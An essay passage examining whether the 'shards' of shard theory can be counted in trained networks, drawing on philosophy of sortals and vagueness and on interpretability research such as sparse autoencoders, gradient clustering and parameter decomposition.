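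Philosophers use the word "sortal" for a concept that lets us say what a thing is or count things of its kind, though they disagree about which of these matters most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sortals* describes David Wiggins's example of a concept that lets us identify things but not always count them. We know what a crown is, and we can tell whether this crown is the same one as yesterday's. But the papal crown consists of crowns, so there's no definite answer to how many crowns its wearer has on. Shards that consist of subshards present the same difficulty if the subshards are also shards, as they are under Chan's short form of the definition. One could therefore recognise and study a shard even if there were no definite number of shards.

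Counting can also require less than a full criterion of identity. To establish that a room contains exactly two tables, it's enough to show that these two are different and that any table in the room is one of them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, being in entirely separate places is usually enough to show that physical objects are different, and nobody has to settle what to say about partly overlapping ones. A researcher could treat F, G, H, J and K the same way, taking an overlap below 0.1 as proof of different shards and one above 0.7 as proof of the same shard, and make no judgment about anything in between. With the baby's five habits, that policy leaves nine of the ten pairs undecided.

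Vague borders raise a separate worry, since it may be unclear whether a stray computation belongs to a shard at all. Peter Unger posed the general puzzle in 1980, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many* surveys the answers. A cloud's droplets thin out gradually at its edges, so many slightly different collections of droplets qualify equally well as the cloud. If all of them are clouds, there are millions of clouds instead of one, and if none is, there isn't a cloud. Unger accepted that there are no clouds, but most philosophers have looked for a way to keep exactly one.

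David Lewis suggested that in everyday life we count by "almost-identity". The candidate clouds differ by a few droplets out of millions, so we treat them as one. This would work for a shard of a thousand computations with three doubtful members. It doesn't work in the baby example, because the candidate shards AB and BC share only half their members, which is too few to make them almost identical.

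Another answer, supervaluationism, counts a sentence containing a vague word as definitely true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the word precise. "There is one cloud" can then be definitely true even though, for each particular collection of droplets, it is indefinite whether that collection is the cloud. This helps shard theory in the case of F, G, H, J and K. Even if a few borderline computations were added to each group, "there are two shards" would be definitely true as long as every reasonable way of drawing the borders gave two groups. For the baby's habits, the reasonable ways of drawing borders give anything from one to five shards, so no exact number is definitely true.

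A critic of supervaluationism might say that it assumes there is exactly one cloud when it ought to show this. Its defenders can reply that the count was obvious to begin with, and that a theory of vagueness should preserve it. But while we can see that there is one cloud, Turner and Pope's readers have no comparable view of how many shards a toddler has, so supervaluationism can't be used to turn a vague collection of circuits into a definite number of shards.

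Willard Van Orman Quine's example of a two-peaked mountain is closer to the baby's case. The peaks turn out to be less connected than they looked, and one could count one mountain or two, but not three by adding the whole to its two peaks. For some networks, contexts may at best support a similarly partial answer, such as two or three shards, depending on how one draws them, but certainly not ten.

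### Different shards, same choices

So far the researcher has had a list of computations and only needed to group them. A researcher who starts from behaviour must also infer the list, and several different lists may be consistent with the same behaviour.

The simplest way to make "bidding" precise is to let each shard add points to the options it favours, in proportion to how active it is, with more points making an option more probable. Write v₁ and v₂ for the lists of points that two shards give when fully active, and a₁(x) and a₂(x) for how active they are in context x. The total points are

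a₁(x)v₁ + a₂(x)v₂.

Exactly the same total results from

½(a₁(x) + a₂(x))(v₁ + v₂) + ½(a₁(x) − a₂(x))(v₁ − v₂),

as one can check by multiplying out: the mixed terms a₁v₂ and a₂v₁ cancel. This is also a sum of two shards, but they are different shards with different activating contexts.

Suppose a toddler can go for juice, go for a hug or stay put. A juice shard gives 4 points to juice, and a hug shard gives 2 points to the hug. Rewriting the sum replaces them with a "treat shard", which gives 4 points to juice and 2 to the hug, and a "juice-over-hug shard", which gives 4 points to juice and takes 2 from the hug.

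| What is nearby | Juice shard's activity | Hug shard's activity | Treat shard's activity | Juice-over-hug shard's activity | Total points for juice, hug, staying put |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice only | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4, 0, 0 |
| Parent only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0, 2, 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4, 2, 0 |

Observing the toddler's choices in these situations could not give us evidence for one pair of shards over the other. But the pairs differ in what activates their shards, and the context criterion depends on this. The juice shard is off when only the parent is nearby, while the treat shard is never off.

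The number of shards isn't fixed either. The juice shard, like the friends term in a utility function, can be split without changing the total. For instance, it could become a weekday shard and a weekend shard that each give 4 points to juice on their own days.

Choosing the description with the fewest shards settles how many shards the toddler in the table has, but not which ones. It merges the weekday and weekend pieces, because both give the same points. The toddler still needs at least two shards, because no single list of points can be scaled to produce both "4, 0, 0" and "0, 2, 0". But the two shards could be juice and hug, or treat and juice-over-hug. Real measurements also contain noise, which further shards have to explain unless the researcher tolerates some error. The researcher then has to choose another cut-off, for how much error to tolerate.

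One could instead prefer shards that are rarely active, which fits the theory's emphasis on context. Across the three situations, the juice and hug shards are active four times in total and their replacements five times, so this preference favours juice and hug. By itself, though, it would also favour splitting the juice shard by day of the week, because each piece is active less often than the whole. Taken to the extreme, it would give every context its own shard. A researcher who wants both few shards and rarely active ones has to decide how much extra activity to accept in order to avoid adding a shard, and the count will depend on that choice.

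Even with a sensible penalty, preferring rare activity can lead the researcher to the wrong shards. Suppose juice and a parent are always available together. At home the juice shard's activity is 2 and the hug shard's is 1, and on outings these are reversed. The points are then 8, 2 and 0 at home, and 4, 4 and 0 on outings. The description with the least activity has a "home shard" that gives the first list and an "outing shard" that gives the second, with only one active at a time. It contains neither the juice shard nor the hug shard, although we assumed those are the shards the toddler has. To find them, the researcher would need situations in which one is active without the other.

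### Looking for gaps

A defender of shard theory can fairly object that the baby's five habits are a worst case. The habits form an even series because their contexts do, but most contexts in life don't. The contexts that remind someone of Oreos have little in common with those in which somebody insults their sister, and few situations lie halfway between. If most shards are inactive most of the time, as the theory suggests, most pairs of computations might overlap either a lot or very little, as F, G, H, J and K do.

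Ordinary concepts also don't have to work in every invented case. De Clercq and Horsten remark that everyday criteria of identity are often logically faulty but work well enough, given how the world happens to be. Geographers count mountains without knowing where each one ends. To handle double summits, lists of mountains often require a minimum drop between one peak and the next. The total depends on the minimum chosen, but two peaks with a deep valley between them count as two mountains on any list.

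I think this reply shows only that contexts *could* fix a number, at least roughly. Whether they do depends on the particular learner, and it is fairly clear what sort of data would help to answer that.

A researcher would record how active many computations are across many contexts, then calculate the overlap for every pair. One minus the overlap behaves like a distance, so the direct route from A to C is never longer than the route through B. If A and B overlap by at least 0.8, and so do B and C, then A and C must overlap by at least 0.6. If no pair in the network has an overlap from 0.6 up to 0.8, then A and C must also overlap by at least 0.8, which makes "overlaps by at least 0.8" transitive. A gap in the right part of the scale is therefore enough to divide the computations into definite groups, and the wider the gap, the less the choice of cut-off matters.

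But the researcher's choice of tests can create such a gap. If the researcher tests the baby's five habits using ten scenes with the juice at the third distance and one scene at each of the others, A, B and C respond to all ten, and D and E respond to none of them. The overlap of A and B rises from 0.6 to 0.86, and that of A and C from 0.33 to 0.73, while the overlap of C and D falls from 0.6 to 0.21. The overlap of D and E stays at 0.6. Any cut-off from 0.3 to 0.6 now gives two shards, ABC and DE, by either rule, even though nothing about the baby has changed.

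So a gap is convincing only if it remains when the set of contexts changes, including after a search for cases in between. If someone finds one group of computations that responds to juice in view and another that responds to juice behind the baby, they should try juice at the edge of vision, behind a glass door and in a mirror. They should also try contexts that activate one suspected shard but not the other, since such contexts distinguished the juice shard from the hug shard.

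Hennig (2015) argues in *What are the true clusters?* that data alone can't determine which groups are the true ones, because the answer also depends on what the researcher wants them for. A real division may leave no gap in the data, as when men and women give much the same answers to an attitude survey. There may also be gaps at several levels, as in biology between subspecies, species and families, and then researchers have to say which level they mean. Hennig thinks researchers should state what they require of a group, so that others can still check whether the data meet it.

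Shard theorists who use the context criterion would have to say at which level a shard lies, and even a clean gap between contexts may not divide shards the way they want. The same pouch of juice can't be both in front of someone and behind them, so a clean gap could separate grabbing the juice from turning round to it, even though Pope and Turner assign both to a single juice-shard.

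## Does a shared reinforcement history fix the number?

Sorting by history keeps the baby's grabbing and turning round together, because juice rewarded both. For an artificial network, the whole history is also available. Each training step changes the parameters by a definite amount, known as an update, and the people running the training can save every one. If θ₀ stands for the parameters before reinforcement learning and Δ₁ to Δ_T for the updates, the finished network is

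θ_T = θ₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T.

The updates therefore account for everything that reinforcement did to the network. But almost no two updates are identical, so a shard theorist still has to say which ones are similar.

### Turning the definition into code

In *Operationalizing the definition of a shard*, Jacob Drori proposes something measurable to stand in for each phrase of Pope and Turner's definition. Drori admits that the choices are somewhat arbitrary and that the aim was to get quickly to something one could program.

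Drori replaces "contextually activated computations" with directions in the network's parameter space. A direction specifies how far each parameter moves relative to the others, so a single direction can strengthen circuits in several layers at once. Drori would find these directions by parameter decomposition, which splits a network into simple parts that add up to the original, with as few as possible in use at a time (AXRP, *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, 2025).

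Drori replaces "reinforcement events" with updates. Updates are lists of numbers, so we can calculate how similar two of them are, which is hard to do for rewards. Updates also cover cases where no reward arrives. *RL training processes create actors, not graders* notes that in actor-critic training, the algorithm strengthens an action if it leads to a state with a higher evaluation than the one before. But the substitution isn't exact, because training programs usually combine many attempts into one update, which may mix rewards for quite different things.

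Drori counts two updates as similar if they fall in the same cluster. One update may teach several things, so the clusters have to be able to overlap, and Drori suggests finding them with a sparse autoencoder. It would approximate each update as

Δ_t ≈ c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_K d_K,

where d₁ to d_K are the vectors in its dictionary and most of the weights c₁ to c_K are zero. The updates that use d₁ form one cluster and those that use d₂ form another, while an update that uses both belongs to both. Each dictionary vector is then a shard.

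Unlike the founding definition, this one would produce a number. It also avoids the transitivity problem, because clusters can share members. But the last step doesn't require a shard to depend on context. If trainers reward only short answers, a direction that shortens every answer could be a dictionary vector, and so a shard, even though it is always active.

The method may also give a different count from Pope and Turner's for the baby. Suppose one parameter controls grabbing, another turning round and a third crying. When the juice is in view, the baby only grabs it, and the update is (1, 0, 0). Later the baby turns round and then grabs, which gives (1, 1, 0). Later still it cries, turns to the parent and grabs, which gives (1, 1, 1). A dictionary with one vector per habit needs one, two and three vectors to describe these updates. A dictionary that contains the three updates themselves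 needs only one vector each time, so an autoencoder trained for sparsity will learn that one. The method then counts three shards, "grab", "turn and grab", and "cry, turn and grab". Pope and Turner would count one, because all three updates followed a taste of juice, even though they changed the network in different ways.

### Storage, size and sparsity

Drori expects practical problems too. Saving the updates takes a lot of memory, because each one contains a value for every parameter in the network. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that the gradients of a 32-billion-parameter model (the values used to compute an update) take up 128 gigabytes. Updates stored at the same precision would fill about 51 terabytes after 400 steps. Drori suggests studying a small subset of the parameters, or training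 the autoencoder alongside the network and keeping only the most recent updates.

The autoencoder would also be enormous. Each dictionary vector has one number for every parameter in the network, so a dictionary of 500 vectors contains 500 times as many numbers as the network does. Drori points to L3D, a method from *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025). L3D looks for directions in parameter space such that any given sample's gradient can be reconstructed from a few of them. It saves space by considering only low-rank directions. For example, a rank-one change to a 1,000 by 1,000 table of parameters is the product of two lists of 1,000 numbers, so storing it takes 2,000 numbers instead of a million.

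Finally, the updates may not be sums of a few vectors. Drori thinks this problem may not arise, partly because many people expect reinforcement learning to boost or suppress a small number of existing circuits, and partly because of a finding that it changes few parameters.

### How much does reinforcement learning change?

That finding comes from *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of published language models before and after reinforcement learning. Across ten models and seven training algorithms, between 68.5% and 96% of the parameters stayed the same. Ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The researchers then repeated two of the reinforcement-learning runs, freezing every parameter except those that had changed the first time.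 The resulting models did at least as well on every test as those from the first runs, and no parameter differed between the two versions by more than 0.0001.

Reinforcement can change few parameters and still move a network in many directions, so a small count of changed parameters doesn't show that it adds only a few shards. If training alters only the diagonal of a 1,000-by-1,000 table, it changes 0.1% of the entries, yet describing the change exactly takes 1,000 rank-one directions. Mukherjee and colleagues found changes that were similarly sparse but high in rank. In the four models they checked, the average rank was over 99% of the maximum possible, which is a problem for a method that saves memory by assuming low rank.

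An approximate description may still be short, because rank counts every direction, including those along which the parameters barely moved. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) examined a model that had learned chess by reinforcement and found that, in the table of parameters that changed most, one direction accounted for 89% of the change, measured by squared size. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) splits updates similarly and reports that the leading directions account for a substantial part of the performance gain. The number of directions therefore depends on how much of the change one is willing to ignore.

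The unchanged parameters also depend on how computers round numbers. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal repeated their training with 32-bit numbers instead of the 16-bit format bfloat16. The models performed identically, but the updates were no longer sparse. Miahi and Belilovsky explain that about 99% of the parameters have a nonzero gradient at each step, so training pushes on nearly all of them. But bfloat16 registers a change only if it is larger than about 1/256 of the parameter. For a parameter of 0.01, that is about 0.00004. A typical update is 0.000003, so it takes about thirteen in the same direction before the stored number changes. An autoencoder trained on the full-precision updates would therefore have to describe small movements in almost every parameter.

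The visible changes also tend to fall on the same parameters, which rounding alone doesn't explain. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared five models that other groups had made from one pretrained model, using different data and several algorithms. In one table of parameters, the sets that changed in any two models overlapped by 0.58 on average, compared with 0.43 by chance. (Overlap is measured as it was for the baby's five habits, with changed parameters in place of contexts.) They conclude that which parameters visibly change depends on the pretrained model and hardly at all on what the trainers reward.

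*Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the directions of the changes, instead of their locations, in two models that had started from the same pretrained model and had both learned mathematics by reinforcement. In nearly every layer, the two total changes were close to perpendicular, so their directions had almost nothing in common. This is compatible with Zhu and colleagues' result, because two changes can alter the same parameters and still be perpendicular, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) are.

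Training on code resembles training on mathematics when we compare which parameters changed, but two runs of training on mathematics look unrelated when we compare the directions of change. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that each run found its own shortcut to the same skill. Another possible explanation is that most of the movement is noise. Suppose each run moves a distance of 1 in a useful direction that both share, and a distance of 10 in a random direction of its own. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, the similarity of the two total changes is then about 0.01, even though the runs learned exactly the same thing. The measured comparisons cover whole training runs, whereas Drori's method compares single updates within one run. They still show that two reasonable measures of whether training histories are similar can give opposite results.

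### Who chooses the number of shards?

The size of an autoencoder's dictionary is a setting that can change the number of shards counted. Suppose every reward for apple juice produces the update (10, 1) and every reward for grape juice produces (10, −1). A one-vector dictionary can contain (10, 0), which captures 99% of each update by squared size. A two-vector dictionary can contain both updates exactly. There are therefore one or two shards, depending on the size of the dictionary and on whether an error of 1% matters.

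A large enough dictionary can reconstruct the updates without capturing any similarities between them. If there are 400 updates and room for 500 vectors, each update can have its own vector. The reconstruction is then perfect and as sparse as possible, but the 400 "shards" are just a copy of the training record. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) warns of a similar failure when decomposing a finished network, where researchers could invent a separate part for every input and end up with a lookup table.

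Nobody appears to have published a trial of Drori's proposal on reinforcement learning, but researchers have sorted gradients in related ways. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) took 10,000 fragments of text that a small language model predicted well and clustered them by gradient to find separate mechanisms. The closest match to Drori's idea is *Gradient Atoms* (2026), by J Rosser at the University of Oxford. Rosser fine-tuned a version of Google's Gemma model on 5,000 pairs of instructions and answers, calculated how each pair would change the model's parameters, and used dictionary learning to rewrite these gradients as sums of a few vectors, which Rosser calls atoms.

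There were 500 atoms because Rosser set the dictionary to that size. To pick out the good ones, Rosser gave each atom a coherence score, which is the average similarity between the gradients of the examples that use it most. The number of coherent atoms depended both on the cut-off and on the penalty for using many atoms at once:

| Sparsity penalty | Examples per atom (median) | Atoms with coherence above 0.5 | Atoms with coherence above 0.1 |
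|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | About 2,500 | 3 | About 20 |
| 0.1 | About 100 | 5 | 43 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The atoms aren't arbitrary. Several of the best correspond to recognisable tasks, such as simple arithmetic, correcting grammar and answering yes or no. Rosser also moved the model's parameters along five of the atoms. Moving them along the atom for bulleted lists raised the share of answers with bullets from 33% to 94%, and moving them the other way lowered it to zero. This is good evidence that the atom affects behaviour. But its coherence was only 0.103, so requiring a coherence above 0.5, which leaves five shards, would exclude it.

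The atoms don't correspond neatly to behaviours either. Among the fifty most coherent, three are about grammar and five are about writing code. Rosser suggests that the grammar atoms may reflect different levels of sentence complexity, and the code atoms different families of programming languages. Someone could merge the grammar atoms into one shard, but the method gives no reason to do so, and a larger dictionary might divide them further. Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, says that training bigger sparse autoencoders on the same model gives more and finer features and doesn't converge on a "true" decomposition. This was about activations, the numbers that pass through a network as it runs, but the same could easily happen with updates.

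Rosser's experiment also differs from Drori's proposal in that the training examples were answers to imitate, with no reward, and Rosser measured all the gradients on a single version of the model. The atoms therefore show which examples would push that model in similar directions, but not which updates did so during training, when the parameters were different. Testing the history criterion would require saving the updates during reinforcement learning.

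### Same weights, different pasts

A more basic objection remains even with a perfect record of updates. Suppose robots A and B start with the same values for two parameters, one that controls grabbing and one that controls turning round. Robot A's trainers reward the two habits only when they occur together. They do this twice, and each update is (1, 1). Robot B's trainers reward the habits separately, twice each, which gives two updates of (1, 0) and two of (0, 1). Both robots end up with 2 added to each parameter.

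The robots now have identical weights, so they will behave the same way in every situation. If their training algorithms start afresh, further training on the same experiences will also change them in the same way. Yet the history criterion can assign them different numbers of shards. In Drori's version, A's updates need one dictionary vector and B's need two.

A finished network doesn't retain everything that happened during its training. In one run that Mukherjee and colleagues studied, about 8% of the parameters received changes that later cancelled out. Differences in history that two finished networks don't retain can't explain any difference in what they do. This is a problem for shard theory, which uses shards to explain choices such as hiding a packet of Oreos.

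A defender can reply that many good concepts depend on history. A burn from a lamp isn't sunburn, even if it looks exactly like it. The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander defend a similar view of biological functions. On their view, the heart's function is to pump blood rather than to make a thumping noise, because pumping helped earlier animals survive and so explains why there are hearts today. Both accept the odd consequence that if a perfect duplicate of a person came together by chance, its heart would pump blood but wouldn't have that function.

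This view also gives some support to Lang's decision to leave computations like those behind the baby's ear-scratching out of a shard. The scratching did nothing to bring the juice, just as thumping did nothing to keep animals alive.

But it doesn't help much with counting. We can establish that someone has one heart by looking at their anatomy, before we ask what selection favoured it for. We don't need to count the occasions on which pumping saved an animal's life. For shards, the history criterion was supposed to determine both how many there are and what each was reinforced for.

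I think it is better to treat reinforcement history as evidence about shards than as what defines them. If the same rewards always strengthened two computations together, that is a reason to look for a connection between them in the trained network. On this view, robots A and B have the same number of shards because they have the same weights, and their training records are only clues to that number.

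### When the circuits were already there

Language models raise a different difficulty. Most of their training is pretraining, where they learn to predict text, and reinforcement learning comes afterwards. Several studies listed in *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) suggest that later training mostly works with what the model learned in pretraining. In one, fine-tuning strengthened a circuit that already tracked which things a text was about. In another, training on people's preferences left an existing ability in place but bypassed it. *Neural Thickets* (2026) likewise describes its results as consistent with the view that later training selects or sharpens skills latent in the pretrained model.

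It's unclear whether a circuit that reinforcement didn't create counts as "downstream" of reinforcement, as Pope and Turner's definition requires. Excluding such circuits leaves out much of the machinery that produces the rewarded behaviour, but including every circuit that reinforcement strengthens may make shards too broad. Nearly every rewarded answer uses the model's grammar circuits, for instance, so they could end up in every shard.

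Pretraining could count as a kind of reinforcement, since it also makes successful computations more likely to run again. But then a shard theorist has to decide which successful predictions are similar. Grouping them all together because each predicted the next piece of text gives the model one shard, while grouping them by subject gives it as many shards as there are subjects.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe give the best evidence that reinforcement does more than strengthen existing circuits. They pretrained a small model on chains of simple steps that replace some symbols with others, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. At first, reinforcement strengthened the individual steps. Later the model began combining several steps into one and carrying out independent steps together, and it reused these shortcuts on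 other problems. They also trained Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, to simplify logical circuits. Within 16 attempts, the trained model could find compressed solutions that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before training.

So reinforcement can build new procedures, although it built these from pretrained ingredients. That is compatible with Pope and Turner's account, because the juice-shard also uses the baby's model of the room, which the baby learned without reward. Similarly, feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before any animal flew with them, and selection for flight could still give them a new function.

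On this reply, a shard can include an existing circuit that reinforcement has put to a new use, but several kinds of reward may put the same circuit to use. *Control-Diverse Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes how control over the gains from training on several tasks can collapse into one channel that the tasks share, and proposes a training method that keeps that control separate. If rewards for mathematics and rewards for code both strengthen such a channel, sorting by history puts it in two shards. Whether it is one mechanism or two close together depends on the structure of the finished network, so we can't settle it from a record of updates.

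## Do trained networks divide into separate circuits?

A search for separate mechanisms inside a trained network may not find any. Beren Millidge's *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory* (2022) raised this doubt early. Millidge could see why a learner would repeat behaviour that had led to reward, but asked why that behaviour should split into shards and what it would mean for the shards to compete.

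### Separate, interlocked or divided by perception

Millidge read shard theory as predicting that training builds loosely coupled subnetworks, each producing some behaviour that reward has strengthened. On this reading, a subnetwork is more active the more the situation resembles those in which it led to reward, and the subnetworks compete at the output. The alternative is that all the circuits are tightly coupled, so each reward adjusts the whole network and slightly changes the probability of every action. Millidge called this the "one-big-circuit" perspective and thought it might be correct.

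Behaviour is a poor guide to which view is right, because competition at the output makes even separate circuits look connected. The usual final step in a network, softmax, makes each option's probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its points. If the toddler's shards give 4 points to juice, 2 to a hug and none to staying put, the probability of the hug is 0.12. Disabling the juice circuit raises this to 0.79, even though the hug circuit is unchanged. To find out whether the two circuits are separate, a researcher has to look at the points before softmax.

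A third possibility is that the divisions lie in perception. A network might first identify its situation and select a suitable action, such as eating a lollipop, and then translate that action into muscle movements. It would have no separate circuits for competing behaviours, but it might have what Millidge called "perceptual shards", each tied to one interpretation of the scene. Suppose a child sees something small, red and round. One circuit favours "lollipop", another favours "ball", and a single mechanism then acts on whichever is stronger. There are two competing interpretations but only one mechanism for action, so the number of shards depends on which of these we count.

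A commenter on Millidge's essay suggested that reflex-like shards might promote actions directly, while others compete to control a shared module that searches for the best action. The shards in the second group would have separate circuits leading into the module but share the circuits inside it.

The evidence available in 2022 was mixed. Researchers had mapped much of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, and to Millidge it looked more like one big circuit. Curve detectors fed fur detectors, which fed dog detectors, and a typical feature in a later layer depended on many in earlier ones, though some branches did specialise. In transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, researchers had found circuits that looked more independent. One continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Another completes "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to" with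 "Mary". Millidge advised caution because people understood transformers much less well than InceptionV1. Almost nobody had studied a reasonably large network trained by reinforcement to choose actions, the kind shard theory most directly concerns.

### Do larger dictionaries find the same features?

Much of the research since then bears on the more basic question of whether a network has a definite list of parts. Many researchers looked for the parts among "features", which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". They found candidate features by applying sparse autoencoders to a network's activations, and some hoped that a large enough dictionary of candidates would contain the network's true features.

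Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) test that hope in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its units divides into smaller ones).

Researchers already knew of one obstacle, called feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary breaks one feature into several. For example, a small dictionary in a 2023 experiment had a single feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. A larger dictionary for the same network had three, one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Splitting would be fairly harmless if the larger dictionary only subdivided the features of the smaller one, because we could then count at whichever level we liked.

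But Leask and colleagues found that larger dictionaries also capture information that smaller ones miss, in addition to subdividing their vectors. They trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 vectors. They then moved vectors from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and checked whether the smaller one reconstructed the activations better. Reconstruction tended to improve when the added vectors were unlike any in the smaller dictionary, so these vectors carried information it had missed. Adding vectors that closely resembled existing ones tended to worsen reconstruction, because the dictionary then represented the same information twice. Of the 1,536 vectors in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". The reconstruction error was still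 falling at the largest size.

Larger dictionaries also merge features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six vectors are enough to describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. A dictionary with nine vectors can give each combination, such as "blue square", its own vector, so that only one is active at a time. Training for sparsity favours the nine-vector dictionary, as it favoured "turn and grab" under Drori's method, even though the network has only six features.

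To see whether real dictionaries contain such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the dictionary of the first. It represented each of the 49,152 vectors in that dictionary as a combination of about four vectors from a smaller dictionary of 2,304. The vector for Albert Einstein became a mixture of vectors for scientists, famous people, Germany, words that start with a capital E and a few other things. Given only descriptions of the vectors in such a mixture, a language model picked the right original vector out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

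This is good evidence that many of the vectors aren't atomic, but the second dictionary accounted for only 55% of the variation among them. Much of the Einstein vector may therefore be specific to Einstein. Leask and colleagues studied two language models and remain unsure whether canonical units exist. They conclude that simply enlarging the dictionary is unlikely to find them and advise researchers to choose a size that suits the task.

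The average number of vectors active at once stayed fairly steady, at 35 with the smallest dictionary and 44 with the largest, which was 128 times the size. The number of features active at a given moment may therefore be more stable than the total number of features. But all eight autoencoders had the same penalty for activity, and a different penalty would have changed the averages.

### Eighty-five circuits for one behaviour

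Researchers can also start from a behaviour and look for the circuit that produces it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this method gives a unique answer, using networks small enough to check every candidate.

They trained one of their networks, which had two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They defined a circuit as any connected subset of the neurons and connections, and counted it as perfect if it gave every right answer with the rest of the network removed. The network had 85 perfect circuits.

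Méloux and colleagues then tried to explain each circuit by assigning every neuron a logical operation that fitted its activations. XOR allows several explanations, such as "either input but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The average circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations, and there were more than 45,000 in total. They also chose two algorithms in advance and looked for neurons that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm's steps would. They found both algorithms in the same network, with 159 ways of matching them to neurons.

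The test inflates these numbers because adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit creates a second perfect circuit, which shouldn't count as a new mechanism. Preferring the smallest circuit still didn't narrow the candidates to one explanation in these experiments.

When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. They also found at least 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

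More encouragingly, the number of explanations fell as the number of logical functions a network had to compute at once rose from one to four. Beyond four, there was no clear change. This is plausibly because a network that computes more functions has less spare capacity for rival explanations. Language models perform many tasks, so they might allow fewer rival explanations than their size suggests, but nobody can enumerate their circuits to check.

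The surplus of explanations is a problem for anyone counting a network's mechanisms, because two explanations that work equally well may contain different numbers of steps. For many other purposes, such as predicting or controlling the network, any explanation that works will do. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists also have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

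### Splitting up the parameters

Parameter decomposition, which Drori wanted to use for finding shards, uses a stricter test. A set of parts has to produce the right output whether a researcher removes all the other parts, some of them or none. Because the parts must also add up to the original network, the researcher can't include the same machinery twice.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first such method, attribution-based parameter decomposition. It searches for components, each of which can involve any of the network's parameters, and it tries to make three quantities small:

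- the difference between the sum of the components and the original parameters
- the error in the output when only the few most relevant components run on a given input
- the complexity of each component in use, which is greater if it involves more directions or more layers

They tried it on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One compresses five features into a layer of two numbers and then reconstructs them, and another does the same with forty features and ten numbers. A third computes 100 simple functions, one for each input, using 50 neurons, so each neuron contributes to several functions. The fourth spreads this work over two layers.

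| Toy network | Known mechanisms | What the method recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 numbers | 5 | All 5, about 11% too small |
| 40 features in 10 numbers | 40 | All 40, about 6% too small |
| 100 functions, one layer of 50 neurons | 100 | A component for each, though some also did part of a second job |
| 100 functions, two layers of 25 neurons | 100 | Similar, but more components did two jobs |

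This is about as close as anyone has come to correctly counting a network's mechanisms. The researchers supplied more components than needed, 130 for the third network and 200 for the fourth, and expected the surplus to fall out of use during training. But they had to set a limit on how many components could be active at a time, and the method failed if the limit was much too high or too low. For a network whose mechanisms nobody knows, there would usually be no way to choose this limit in advance.

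Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, removed that setting. Their method estimates how important each component is on each input, from 0 to 1, then multiplies the component by a random number between its importance and 1. A component with importance 1 stays the same, while one with importance 0.2 may shrink to as little as a fifth of its size. Training pushes the importances towards zero but also penalises any change in the network's output, so a component can have low importance only on inputs where the network can do without it. This method recovered the known mechanisms in all the earlier toy networks and in two harder ones that the first method could barely handle.

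It also removes much of the incentive for feature splitting. Suppose one mechanism of strength 1 handles all base64 text, and the method considers replacing it with three, for letters, digits and encoded text. If each of the three could do its job alone, each would need strength 1, so their combined strength would be 3 and the parts would no longer add up to the network. If each has strength ⅓ instead, every piece of base64 text needs all three, so the total importance rises from 1 to 3. Either way, the split makes the decomposition worse. An autoencoder's vectors don't have to add up to anything fixed.

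*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes the 2026 successor, which works on a real but small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, about a three-hundredth as many as GPT-NeoX-20B. It chooses removals that do as much damage as possible, because random removals can make a necessary part look dispensable by chance. Most of the resulting parts were interpretable, and they showed less splitting than transcoders, which are dictionary methods that imitate what a layer does. The researchers also used the parts to edit by hand how the model predicts words about emotion. In the attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, a typical part spanned several of the "heads" into which designers divide such layers, so a network's functional divisions needn't match its designed ones.

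But the two later methods do not count mechanisms. To save memory, they look for subcomponents, each of which is a rank-one piece of a single table of parameters. A mechanism that involves several layers, or more than one direction in a layer, consists of several subcomponents, which someone has to group. Bushnaq and colleagues could do this easily for the toy networks because they knew the right groups. For the language model, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* provides a clustering procedure, which requires choosing another setting. The researchers seldom used it because most subcomponents made sense individually, so they have a list of the model's subcomponents without a count of the mechanisms they form.

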